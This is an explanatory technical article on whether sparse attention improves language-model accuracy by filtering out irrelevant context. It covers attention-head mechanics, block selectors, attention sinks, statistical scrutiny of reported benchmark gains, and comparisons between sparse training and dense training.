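# Whether sparse attention improves accuracy by filtering irrelevant context, and what this shows about attention heads

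## Attention heads, sparse attention and three meanings of "irrelevant"

Sparse attention methods let a language model read only part of its input at each step. Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network in which components called attention heads carry information from one place in a text to another. In standard, or dense, attention, each head weighs every earlier token (a word or a piece of one), so the computation needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length. Engineers designed sparse attention to reduce this computation and expected to lose some accuracy, but on some long inputs accuracy rises. In *Simplified Sparse Attention via Gist Tokens*, Mao, Li and Fox (2026) trained a model to compress each chunk of its context into a few summary tokens and to read in full only the chunks whose summaries match the current query. In retrieval-augmented generation,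 where a model answers from documents that a search has fetched, it could beat a dense model by more than 5.7 points, although the dense model had also had further training. Mao and colleagues attribute their result to denoising, the usual explanation, which holds that sparse attention improves accuracy by removing the contribution of irrelevant tokens.

Sparse attention improves accuracy in some models but not in others. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Sparse Attention via Learned Grouping*, sort tokens into learned groups and let distant tokens interact only within a group. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on books and compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The sparse version did better at 124 million parameters (30.3 against 31.4) but slightly worse at 774 million (20.7 against 20.4) and 1.5 billion (19.7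 against 19.3). Interpreting these results requires knowing what a head computes and what sparse attention removes from it.

### What one attention head computes

A transformer maintains a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back to it. The attention heads within a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output independently of the others. A head works with short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers.

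Consider one head at one position. From the residual stream there it computes a query vector, q. From the stream at every position j up to and including its own it computes a key vector, kⱼ, and a value vector, vⱼ. Learned matrices produce all three. The head then scores each token by how well its key matches the query:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Later tokens receive a score of minus infinity, which keeps the head from reading ahead. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head's result is the weighted sum of the values:

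aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₜ exp(sₜ)

o = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

A last matrix maps o to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds it there.

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two separable jobs. It selects which tokens to read from, using queries and keys, and then uses values and the output matrix to determine what information to move. The attention weights describe only the first job. They must also add up to 1 whatever the text contains, so a head cannot give every token zero weight, and each additional token takes some weight from the others.

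### How a selector chooses what to read

Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe the common procedure in *Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity*. The method divides the keys into blocks of consecutive tokens (64 per block in their implementation) and summarises each block as one vector, such as the mean of its keys. It takes the dot product of the query with each summary and keeps the K highest-scoring blocks. It then computes ordinary attention over the tokens in those blocks, using their original keys and values and a softmax normalised over those tokens alone. The summaries are used only to choose blocks. The rule or small network that chooses them is called the selector.

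Selectors that use little compute sometimes choose the wrong blocks. The score of a mean key is the mean of the block's scores, which can hide one strong match. Suppose one token in a 64-token block scores 10 and the rest score 0, while all 64 tokens in another block score 1. The means are 0.16 and 1, so the selector ranks the second block higher. But the exponentials of the scores add up to about 22,000 in the first block and 174 in the second, so dense attention would give the first block more than 99% of their combined weight. Tang and colleagues avoid this by scoring a block with the logarithm of its summed exponentials. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest token score in the block.

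Selectors also differ in how they decide how much to keep. Most keep a fixed number of tokens or blocks. *Double-P* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the smallest set whose weights reach a target, such as 95% of the total, because heads differ widely in how concentrated their weights are. In a retrieval test with 8,000 tokens of context, heads needed an average of 256 tokens to reach the 95% target, but keeping a fixed 256 tokens fell short in over a fifth of them.

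MiniMax-M3, a released model, uses the method of Lai and colleagues. Each query reads 16 blocks of 128 tokens, or at most 2,048 tokens from a context that may hold a million. The model always keeps the block that contains the query, and a small additional scoring network picks the other 15. Several heads share one set of keys and values, and they also share one selection of blocks, so a dropped block is weak evidence that any particular head in the group would have given it little attention.

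Sparse attention methods can select context while the model reads the prompt (prefilling), while it generates text (decoding), or at both stages. Prefilling involves a query at every position, whereas each decoding step adds one query, which draws on the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that making a separate fine-grained selection for every query is impractical during prefilling for the add-on methods it studied. Those methods either pick tokens that all queries share or match blocks of queries with blocks of keys. During decoding, making a new selection at each step takes little computation. Some methods permanently discard tokens at that stage, while others keep all the stored keys and values and select from them again at each step. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) describes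 a method that selects at both stages. During prefilling, each stretch of the prompt attends to itself in full and to selected earlier blocks, and selection during decoding uses the same index.

The stage at which a method drops blocks affects what its results can show. If it drops them only during decoding, dense attention has already mixed information across the prompt's tokens, so the vectors of later tokens may still carry some information from a dropped token.

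Methods also differ in whether the model is trained with sparse attention. Training-free methods add a selector to a dense-trained model and leave its weights unchanged. Other methods use sparse attention during training, so the weights adapt to it and the model is sparse-trained. The ordinary training signal cannot pass through the step that picks the top few blocks, so Lai and colleagues give their selector its own objective, matching the attention weights of the heads it serves. Some experiments by Yao and colleagues fall between the two approaches, because they froze the model and trained only the vectors that define the groups.

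### Four tokens, two of them dropped

Let a head read four tokens, A to D, with scores 2, 1, 0 and 0, and let the selector drop C and D.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Dense weight | Weight after dropping C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0 |

The four exponentials add up to 12.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the dense weights. C and D together have a weight of 2/12.11, or 0.17, which is the discarded mass, α. Without them the sum is 10.11, and the weights of A and B rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

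In general, each kept weight equals its dense weight divided by (1 − α). Here, 0.61/0.83 gives 0.73. Fan and Tan (2026) prove this rule in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*. It follows directly from the softmax formula, since dropping tokens changes only the denominator, so every kept weight grows by the same factor. A has 2.72 times the weight of B both before and after the removal, and the order of the remaining tokens by weight stays the same.

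The factor depends far more on how tokens are selected than on how many are dropped. Fan and Tan kept 32 of 1,024 tokens in GPT-2. Keeping the 32 with the highest weights discarded an average of 0.20 of the attention mass (α), so the remaining weights grew by a quarter. Keeping a window of 32 neighbouring tokens discarded 0.63 of the mass, and keeping 32 random tokens discarded 0.97, which would multiply the remaining weights by more than thirty.

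Most training-free methods are designed to reproduce the dense output as closely as possible. *POEM* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) makes this goal explicit by choosing blocks that minimise the distance between the sparse and dense outputs. By that standard, any difference is an error, and a perfect selector would never score higher than dense attention. If such a method scores higher and the gain is real, some of its errors improved accuracy.

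### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

According to the denoising explanation, the dropped tokens were irrelevant. Papers on sparse attention use "irrelevant", and its opposites "important" and "critical", in at least three ways.

One meaning of "irrelevant" is low attention weight. Ni and colleagues define critical tokens as those with high weights, and most selectors estimate these weights. Each weight is specific to one head and one query, so a token that gets almost no weight from one head may get the most weight from another.

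Another meaning of "irrelevant" is having no bearing on the answer. This depends only on the text and the question. If the question is what year a bridge opened, the sentence giving the year contains the evidence tokens, and a passage about a different bridge is a distractor. *RedKnot* (2026), which describes a system for serving long prompts, uses this meaning when it lists retrieved passages, repeated boilerplate and task-irrelevant spans as sources of noise. On two large models, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its sparse method scores slightly below dense attention at short context and overtakes it as the context grows. But *RedKnot* attributes this to the method retaining the heads and tokens with most of the attention mass, which is the low-weight meaning again. Retaining them filters out passages with no bearing on the answer only if those passages also get little weight.

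In the last sense, a token is irrelevant if it has no causal effect on the output. Only an intervention can establish this, by removing the token or altering what the model computes at its position and checking whether the output changes. Attention weight is an imperfect guide to a token's effect, which also depends on its value vector. If the head above drops only D, its output shifts by 0.09 times the distance between D's value vector and the dense output, so the same weight can produce a large shift or none. Wu and colleagues measured this distance for whole blocks and found that it varied more than twentyfold among blocks of similar mass. Accounting for this variation seems to help only modestly in practice. At equal sparsity, ranking blocks by mass and distance together cut the error in the model's final scores from 2.86 to 2.74, though the method has to estimate the distance with little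 compute and may lose some of the benefit.

Removal tests support the same conclusion. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) ranked tokens by four measures, set the value vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters became at prediction. Raw attention weight was the worst of the four at identifying which tokens mattered. The best measure also accounted for the value vector's length and whether it pointed in the same direction as the layer's output. The texts were at most 512 tokens long, so the size of the gap between the measures at 100,000 tokens is unknown.

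*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives a starker example, from a small transformer trained on a problem in number theory. Activation patching, which replaces the model's internal values at one position and measures the change in its output, had its largest effect at position 31, although a head in the first layer gave that position less than 0.01 of its attention. Position 11 was among the most heavily attended across all layers but was not in the top ten by effect. The model is tiny and specialised, and other heads may have attended more to position 31, but the result shows that one head's attention weights can be a very poor guide to which positions affect the output.

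Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, took the opposite approach and raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%. They found no effect in GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, signs of harm in a larger LLaMA, and mixed effects with a net of about zero in a fourth model. However, they confirmed the added attention only at a distance of five tokens but looked for its effects at 40 to 90, and they ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds. They also note that schemes that discard tokens based on accumulated attention assume that attention tracks causal importance, and this point is better supported than the null result.

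The dispute over denoising is about how far these three meanings coincide. For denoising to explain a gain in accuracy, most low-weight tokens must have no bearing on the answer, or the selector would discard evidence. They must also make the output worse, because dropping tokens that have no effect could not raise a score.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of a head's weight regardless of its meaning. In every large model that has them, sinks are irrelevant in some of the three senses but not in others. ICLR Blogposts' *Don't Look Up (Every Token)* describes the sink as a "do-nothing" option. A head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read can put them on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds very little to the stream. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*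 (2026) traces the sink in that model to three interacting components. Other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these components, so sinks have no single cause.

A sink has high weight and no bearing on the answer, but it still affects the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that when a sink's value is near zero, the output is the average over all other tokens, multiplied by the weight that the sink leaves for them. The rescaling rule therefore applies when a selector removes the sink. If the sink holds 0.8 of the weight, removing it makes the head's small output five times as large. Cunningham and Muça Cirone think the sink does more than scale the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, its value vector points slightly against those of the other tokens and cancels part of their sum, and predictions got steadily worse as the researchers shrank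 that vector towards zero.

Designers of sparse attention therefore often include a rule that keeps the first few tokens. The selector that Lai and colleagues trained has no such rule, but nearly every query still selects a single early block. If the sparse model in a comparison has lost its sinks, the comparison tests something other than the removal of noise.

### What the test suites measure

Most scores in this field come from three sets of tests. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the model has to retrieve one fact hidden in a long stretch of unrelated text. RULER contains harder variants, mostly made from synthetic text. Nawrot and colleagues use four of its tasks: retrieving the values of four given keys among many others, following chains of variable assignments, finding the ten most frequent words in a list, and answering questions about one document among distractors. LongBench includes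 tasks such as question answering, summarisation and code completion, mostly over real documents.

Synthetic tests are useful here because their makers know exactly which tokens are evidence and can check whether a selector kept them. In a real document, deciding which tokens are evidence is often a matter of judgement. However, Nawrot and colleagues warn that results on RULER may not carry over to realistic text, and they wrote narrative versions of its tasks for that reason. The tasks also differ in how much of the context they need. In a needle test, a selector that finds the right sentence can drop nearly everything else without harm, while counting the most frequent words requires more or less the whole list.

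## Checking that a gain is real when blocks are dropped from a finished model

Training-free methods allow the simplest test of whether dropping tokens helps. A model trained with dense attention answers the same questions twice with the same weights, once using dense attention and once using sparse attention. Training therefore can't explain a difference in score, as it could if the comparison involved a separate model trained with sparse attention. But a higher score may still come from chance, a weak baseline, or something else the method changed.

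### Gains and losses in dense-trained models

In *S2O*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on two 8-billion-parameter models. During prefilling, S2O divides the prompt into segments of 2,048 tokens, and every query reads the earlier part of its own segment in full. For the text before the segment, S2O averages the segment's queries, ranks all the earlier tokens by how well their keys match that average, and reads them in that order, 128 at a time. It stops once a batch adds less than 0.5% to the softmax denominator, so it reads fewer tokens when attention is more concentrated.

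On LongBench v2, a harder successor to LongBench with documents of up to 2 million tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 30.22 with dense attention to 31.41 with S2O, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 34.19 to 32.60. Zhang and colleagues do not give the share of tokens kept on this test. On InfiniteBench, another set of long-document tasks, S2O skipped 92% of the attention computation in Llama and 88% in Qwen. Llama's average score fell from 0.383 to 0.379, and Qwen's stayed at 0.386.

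*Sparser Block-Sparse Attention via Token Permutation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split with PBS-Attn. This method sorts the tokens within each stretch of 256 by the attention they receive from the last block of queries in the prompt, which groups high-weight tokens into the same blocks. It then selects blocks by their mean keys. In Llama-3.1-8B, it computes 58% of the blocks at 8,000 tokens of context and 22% at 128,000. On LongBench v2, Llama's score rose from 28.83 to 29.82, while the score of Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a model built for contexts of up to a million tokens, fell from 35.19 to 34.39. Both models lost less than a point on the original LongBench and two to three points on RULER.

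If irrelevant tokens lower the score under dense attention, removing them should help most in the prompts that contain the most of them. RULER's prompts contain more filler as they get longer, and Zhang and colleagues tested five lengths.

| Context length | Llama: computation skipped | Llama: dense | Llama: S2O | Qwen: computation skipped | Qwen: dense | Qwen: S2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
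| 8K | 32% | 91.53 | 93.03 | 19% | 85.77 | 85.80 |
| 16K | 59% | 87.61 | 90.33 | 44% | 81.81 | 82.73 |
| 32K | 77% | 89.30 | 87.91 | 64% | 81.40 | 80.34 |
| 64K | 88% | 87.96 | 85.29 | 80% | 73.66 | 73.95 |
| 128K | 93% | 75.42 | 72.40 | 89% | 69.50 | 69.97 |

Llama's scores rise at the two shortest context lengths and fall at the other three. S2O skips more of the computation as the context grows, so it may be discarding evidence from the longer prompts, which could hide a benefit from removing filler. But the scores don't show such a benefit. Qwen's scores change by about a point or less in either direction, with no trend across lengths.

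Some methods drop blocks only while the model generates its answer. *Rectified Sparse Attention* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used dense attention on the prompt of a Qwen2.5 model, then selected blocks during decoding and ran a dense pass after every 32 tokens to correct the stored keys and values. On RULER, the dense model averaged 0.549. The sparse model averaged 0.531 when it kept about 5% of the blocks, 0.559 with 10% and 0.552 with 20%. The 10% setting did better than dense attention on question answering (0.625 against 0.563) and multi-key retrieval (0.750 against 0.688), but worse on finding the most frequent words (0.760 against 0.833). Because the prompt was processed densely, even a reliable gain would show only the effect of dropping blocks while the model answers.

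*Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* reports scores for Qwen3.5-4B on all thirteen RULER tasks at 512,000 tokens, with each query selecting about a sixteenth of the prompt. Dense attention has a slightly higher mean score, 91.5 compared with 91.2 for sparse attention. Sparse attention lowered the scores on two multi-key retrieval tasks, from 99.0 to 95.0 and from 96.0 to 92.7. Its largest gain was on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, where the score rose from 76.1 to 79.1. The SQuAD prompts are unusual because the program that generates them repeats paragraphs to reach the required length. At 512,000 tokens the paragraph with the answer appears about two and a half times on average, so a selector can drop one copy and still keep another. When the researchers halved the number of selected tokens, the SQuAD score fell to 74.3, below dense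 attention.

The same researchers tested a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on MRCR, which hides eight similar items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. Sparse attention again made a small gain at the shorter length, scoring 0.668 against 0.655 at 256,000 tokens, but it scored clearly lower at 512,000 (0.504 against 0.564).

*RedKnot* reports the opposite trend. Its method overtakes dense attention at longer contexts because dense accuracy declines while its own stays roughly level. The trend is less consistent on individual datasets. On 2WikiMQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, RedKnot's lead over dense attention with Qwen3.5-397B shrank from 0.06 at 32,000 tokens (0.68 against 0.62) to 0.02 at 64,000 (0.62 against 0.60).

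RedKnot also changes much more than which tokens a head reads. It computes keys and values for each retrieved passage in advance, and most heads reuse them with only small repairs. Much of the information those heads use about a passage was therefore computed without the passages that precede it in the prompt. In deeper layers, RedKnot also skips the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, for tokens that receive little attention. In models that divide this network into many "experts", these tokens skip some or all of them. Any of these changes could raise or lower accuracy on its own. RedKnot makes them all at once in the comparison by context length, so that comparison cannot show that dropping tokens from attention caused the gain.

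### Matching dense attention and exceeding it

Practical selectors make mistakes, which could cancel a benefit from removing noise. Oracle selection avoids this problem by computing the full dense attention weights first, then keeping only the tokens with the highest weights. This saves no computation, but it shows what a selector would achieve if it ranked tokens by weight without error.

Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Kascade* with Llama-3.1-8B on 2WikiMultihopQA, the dataset behind 2WikiMQA. They left the first layer dense because it spreads its attention much more widely than the others. Oracle selection matched the accuracy of dense attention with 2.5% of the tokens (the caption of their plot gives 5%).

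Matching scores after blocks are dropped are good evidence that heads can do without most tokens, but not that those tokens did any harm. The denoising explanation predicts a higher score. The scores would match if the dropped tokens had no effect, if some helped and others hurt by about as much, or if their effect was too small for the test to detect.

The softmax arithmetic also gives reason to expect roughly a match. On another dataset, MuSiQue, where the average prompt has about 2,300 tokens, Deshmukh and colleagues found that the 256 highest-weighted tokens held 95% of the attention in almost every head. Dropping the rest discards 0.05 of the attention mass, and rescaling raises each kept weight by about 5%. This usually changes a head's output only slightly.

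Deshmukh and colleagues describe the oracle as an upper bound on accuracy, which is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce dense attention but not if denoising works. An oracle that ranks tokens by weight will keep a distractor that a head weighs heavily, so a selector that dropped the distractor could score higher. The experiment therefore tests only whether low-weight tokens reduce accuracy, and in this model they appear to have little effect. But prompts of a few thousand tokens contain few such tokens, and the result could be different at 100,000.

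A second oracle experiment shows why practical selectors may fall short. Many methods select tokens once for a whole group of queries, and Deshmukh and colleagues compared two ways of doing this while keeping 10% of the tokens. Computing each query's attention weights and then averaging them preserved accuracy even for large groups, but when the queries were averaged first and one set of weights was computed from the result, accuracy fell as the groups grew. S2O also averages queries first, in groups of 2,048, which may contribute to its losses on long prompts.

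Papers on training-free methods often treat a sparse score a point or so below the dense one as a match, so a sparse score a point or so above it should count as a match too. Zhang and colleagues describe S2O's accuracy as comparable to dense attention's, which fairly describes both the 1.19-point gain in Llama and the 1.59-point loss in Qwen.

### A gain of six questions

LongBench v2 has 503 questions, and the published percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 503. Llama answered 152 questions correctly with dense attention (152/503 = 30.22%) and 158 with S2O (158/503 = 31.41%), a gain of six. Qwen's correct answers fell by eight, from 172 to 164.

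The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the dense Llama score, this is √(0.302 × 0.698/503), or about 2 points. On a fresh set of 503 similar questions, the same model with the same attention would typically score a point or two higher or lower, which is a larger difference than the reported gain.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because both scores come from the same questions and an unusually hard set would lower both. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the questions that one run answered correctly and the other did not. If the kind of attention makes no difference, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either run, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

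S2O gained six more correct answers than it lost, but the totals do not show how many answers changed. Another experiment suggests how many might have. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* reports three runs of its method on the same prompts, changing only the random seed used to group keys. On two retrieval tasks, the scores varied by only one or two points, yet up to 8% of the items changed between correct and incorrect.

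Eight percent of 503 is 40 questions. Suppose, then, that S2O answered 23 questions correctly that dense attention got wrong, and got 17 wrong that dense attention answered correctly. These counts are invented, but they give the reported gain of six. Forty tosses of a fair coin split 23 to 17 or more unevenly 43% of the time, so p is about 0.4, and the gain is well within what chance produces. Other counts give quite different results:

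| Only sparse correct | Only dense correct | Net gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 23 | 17 | 6 | 0.43 |
| 53 | 47 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 27 | 13 | 14 | 0.04 |

The first three rows have the same net gain, so a paper would report the same pair of scores for each. If sparse attention had changed only six answers, all for the better, the result would be fairly convincing. With 40 changed answers, p drops below 0.05 only when the net gain reaches 14 questions, or 2.8 points.

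The same assumption gives a rough idea of how large a test would need to be. If two runs differ on a share s of n answers, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about √(s/n). With s at 8% and n at 503, this is 1.3 points. For a true gain of 1.19 points to equal about two standard errors, the test would need about 2,200 questions, more than four times as many as LongBench v2 has.

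The scores are also close to what guessing would produce. Each question has four options, so random answers would get about 126 of the 503 right, and dense Llama got 152. If the model answered some questions reliably and guessed evenly on the rest, it would answer about 35 reliably and get about 117 of the other 468 right by chance. The number of correct guesses would have a standard deviation of about 9, which is more than the six questions gained. This estimate is rough because real models do not guess evenly. But when a model assigns the options nearly equal probabilities, a slight change in its computations can alter the answer, whether or not the change helped it find the evidence.

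The same test is more informative with stronger models, which score well above chance. Averaged over three runs on the 470 questions that fit in their context, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 64.7 with dense attention and 63.3 with the semantic-block method. Qwen3.5-4B scored 55.7 and 54.5, respectively. Neither model gained, although losses this small could also be noise.

### Two different dense baselines

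S2O and PBS-Attn both reportedly improved Llama-3.1-8B's score, but each gain is smaller than the seven-question difference between the two teams' scores for the same model with dense attention. The dense model answered 145 questions correctly in Wang and colleagues' tests of PBS-Attn and 152 in Zhang and colleagues' tests of S2O. PBS-Attn's score of 150, reported as an improvement, is therefore lower than the dense score in the S2O tests. The two gains may support each other less than they appear to.

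Both teams also tested XAttention, another training-free method, with slightly different settings. It answered 149 questions correctly in one set of tests and 150 in the other, while dense attention answered 145 and 152. XAttention's four-question lead therefore became a two-question deficit almost entirely because the dense score changed. Zhang and colleagues also reran PBS-Attn, and its gain over dense attention shrank from five questions to one. The teams may have worded their prompts differently or used different methods to shorten documents that exceed the model's context.

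Wang and colleagues report that four of the five sparse methods scored higher than dense attention in Llama. All the comparisons use the same dense score, so the four gains are not independent evidence. If that score happened to be low, every method would look better. In Qwen2.5-7B-1M, all five methods scored below dense attention.

### Other sources of a false gain

Researchers who test many settings will find some that beat the baseline by luck. If five settings have no real effect and their measured gains vary independently with a standard error of 1.3 points, the best of the five will show a gain of about 1.5 points on average. That is more than S2O's gain in Llama on LongBench v2. Zhang and colleagues compare S2O with dense attention on 14 average scores, counting each RULER length separately. S2O was higher in seven, lower in six and tied in one, so the Llama result alone would be misleading.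 Similarly, the average of 0.559 from Sun and colleagues is the best of three settings, one of which scored below dense attention.

Choosing a setting with the test data causes the same problem. *RedKnot* picks its configuration for Qwen3.5-397B from a sweep and notes that this configuration lost no accuracy on TriviaQA at 32,000 tokens. The paper also evaluates on TriviaQA, so those results are not an independent check of the configuration.

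A poorly tuned baseline can make a loss look like a gain. Qwen3.5 needs its position information adjusted to read more than 256,000 tokens, and the usual method also rescales the attention scores. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* found that leaving out the rescaling improved both dense and sparse attention in the 4B model. The paper used the setting with the best dense score for both. Tuning only the sparse version would have made some of the improvement from tuning look like a benefit of sparsity.

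Scoring rules can favour one style of answer over another. Many question-answering tests use F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced). If the reference is "1932", the answer "1932" scores 1. "The bridge opened in 1932" is also correct, but its F1 score is only 0.4, because its recall is 1 but its precision is 1/4 ("the" is usually ignored). A sparse method that shortened a model's answers could raise F1 without helping the model find more evidence. Comparing the lengths of the answers would reveal this.

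One gain in Wang and colleagues' LongBench results probably has more to do with output format than with filtering. With dense attention, Qwen2.5-7B-1M scored 3.91 out of 100 on code completion, and the sparse method FlexPrefill raised this to 6.46. The grader compares the model's output with the actual next line of code, so a model that adds comments or explanations can score close to zero even if it understands the program. On LongBench's synthetic tasks, which are mostly retrieval, FlexPrefill lowered the same model's score from 67.50 to 26.67.

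Small tests make all of these problems worse. An average doesn't show how few questions it is based on, although the number can sometimes be estimated from the decimals. In the RULER results of Sun and colleagues, the scores for question answering and multi-key retrieval are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each task had about 32 questions. If so, the gain on each task comes from two questions. Without those four correct answers, the sparse average would be 0.543, below the dense one. The same paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 48.1 to 51.1 on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, and fell from 89.0 to 86.0 on AMC 2023, another competition.

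RedKnot's most striking gain may rest on even less evidence. With Llama-3.3-70B on HotpotQA, it raised the share of answers that exactly match the reference from 0.60 to 0.80. Competing methods scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on these tests. A test of five questions would produce scores in steps of 0.2, and if that is what was used, the gain comes from a single question.

### A checklist for a reported gain

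1. Convert the gain into a number of questions and compare it with the standard error.
2. Find out how many answers changed in each direction, and run a paired test. If the paper gives only totals, treat a gain of less than about 3 points on 500 questions as unproven.
3. Work out what random guessing would score.
4. Look up other published scores for the same model with dense attention on the same test.
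5. Count every model, task and setting that the researchers tried, and check that they chose the setting before they saw the test results.
6. Check that the dense baseline received as much tuning as the sparse method.
7. Compare the length and format of the answers, especially if the score depends on word overlap.
8. List everything that the method changes besides the tokens each head can read.
9. See whether the gain recurs with new random seeds and in a second model.

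## Separating the effect of sparse training from the effect of filtering

When researchers add sparse attention to a model after dense training, accuracy usually stays close to the dense score. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) reports this result even at 50-fold sparsity in larger recent models, including Qwen3.5. Several of the bigger gains, such as the 5.7 points that Mao and colleagues found, come from models trained with sparse attention. A sparse-trained model has different weights from its dense baseline and also reads fewer tokens when it answers.

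### Four combinations of training and inference

A sound test is to train two copies of a model on the same data, one with dense attention and one with sparse, and then run each copy with both kinds of attention.

| | Run dense | Run sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Trained dense | DD: the usual baseline | DS: a training-free method |
| Trained sparse | SD: sparse training without filtering | SS: the usual sparse-trained model |

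The first letter of each label stands for the training and the second for the inference. Most papers compare SS with DD, and that difference is the sum of two others:

SS − DD = (SD − DD) + (SS − SD)

SD − DD is the effect of sparse training on a model that still attends to every token. SS − SD is the effect of dropping tokens from a model whose weights have adapted to sparse attention. With only SS and DD, a reader can't tell how much each effect contributed, and a gain from training could hide a loss from filtering.

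Models tend to do best with the kind of attention they used in training. SD is trained with sparse attention but tested with dense attention, and this mismatch lowers its score. This makes the training effect (SD minus DD) look too small and the filtering effect (SS minus SD) look too favourable. If SD still exceeds DD, the case for a training effect is stronger than the raw difference suggests. Likewise, if SS falls below SD, dropping tokens probably reduced accuracy.

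### Native Sparse Attention

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, trained a model with sparse attention from the start. Their method, NSA, gives each head three branches. In the compression branch, a small network turns each stretch of 32 tokens into one key and one value, with a new stretch starting every 16 tokens, and the query attends to all of these summaries. The selection branch uses the weights on the summaries to rank blocks of 64 tokens, then reads 16 blocks token by token, always including the first block and two nearby ones. The window branch reads the latest 512 tokens. Each branch has its own keys and values, and the head adds up their outputs:

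o = g₁o₁ + g₂o₂ + g₃o₃

The three gates, g₁ to g₃, are numbers between 0 and 1 that another small network computes from the current token's vector.

Yuan and colleagues trained an NSA model and a dense model, each with 27 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens in texts of 8,000 tokens. They then trained both models further on texts of 32,000 tokens. For the AIME competition problems, they also fine-tuned both on mathematical reasoning written by the model DeepSeek-R1.

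| Test | Dense | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Nine general benchmarks, average | 0.443 | 0.456 |
| Ten LongBench tasks, average | 0.437 | 0.469 |
| HotpotQA (in LongBench) | 0.350 | 0.437 |
| English passage retrieval (in LongBench) | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Summaries of government reports (in LongBench) | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| AIME 2024, answers up to 8,192 tokens | 0.046 | 0.121 |
| AIME 2024, answers up to 16,384 tokens | 0.092 | 0.146 |

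The LongBench average leaves out tasks on which all the models scored poorly. The AIME gains amount to about two problems out of 30, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, though they look large as ratios.

These scores fill DD and SS. Yuan and colleagues also filled DS by running the dense model on LongBench with oracle selection, keeping 2,560 tokens per query. This setup averaged 0.423 and scored below dense attention on all ten tasks. Dropping low-weight tokens therefore hurt the dense-trained model slightly but consistently, so NSA's gain of 0.032 must depend on something that changed in training. SD is missing and would be hard to fill because NSA's three sets of keys and values have no simple dense equivalent.

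Yuan and colleagues suggest that NSA may do better on the general benchmarks by "filtering out noise from irrelevant attention pathways". But most of those prompts are short. In a prompt of up to 1,024 tokens, the 16 selected blocks contain the whole text, so NSA drops nothing and filtering can hardly explain a gain.

The branches and gates are a more likely cause of NSA's advantage. The dense baseline has neither the gates nor the extra keys and values. When a gate is close to 0, its branch adds almost nothing to the output, whereas a dense head has to put its weight on an attention sink to get the same effect. Yuan and colleagues also trained 3-billion-parameter models with two other ways of selecting blocks, and both ended with a higher training loss than NSA, so selecting blocks is evidently not enough to produce the advantage.

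### The DeepSeek indexer

DeepSeek, which developed NSA, adopted a simpler design for its released models, called DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which first appeared in DeepSeek-V3.2. As TechTalks' *How sparse attention solves the memory bottleneck in long-context LLMs* (2026) describes it, a small network called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token against the current one, and the model then computes ordinary attention over a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens. Scoring the whole context this way takes little compute. *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention* (Xiu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the indexer has fewer heads than the main model and uses shorter vectors and 8-bit numbers. All the main model's heads attend to the same tokens, which the indexer picks.

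Converting a dense model to sparse attention takes two stages of training. In *LatentIndex* (2026), for example, the first stage trains only the indexer for 400 steps and keeps attention dense. In the second stage, each query attends to 2,048 tokens, and training updates both the indexer and the rest of the model. The converted model has therefore had more training than the dense model it started from, so a fair DD baseline needs the same amount of extra training with dense attention.

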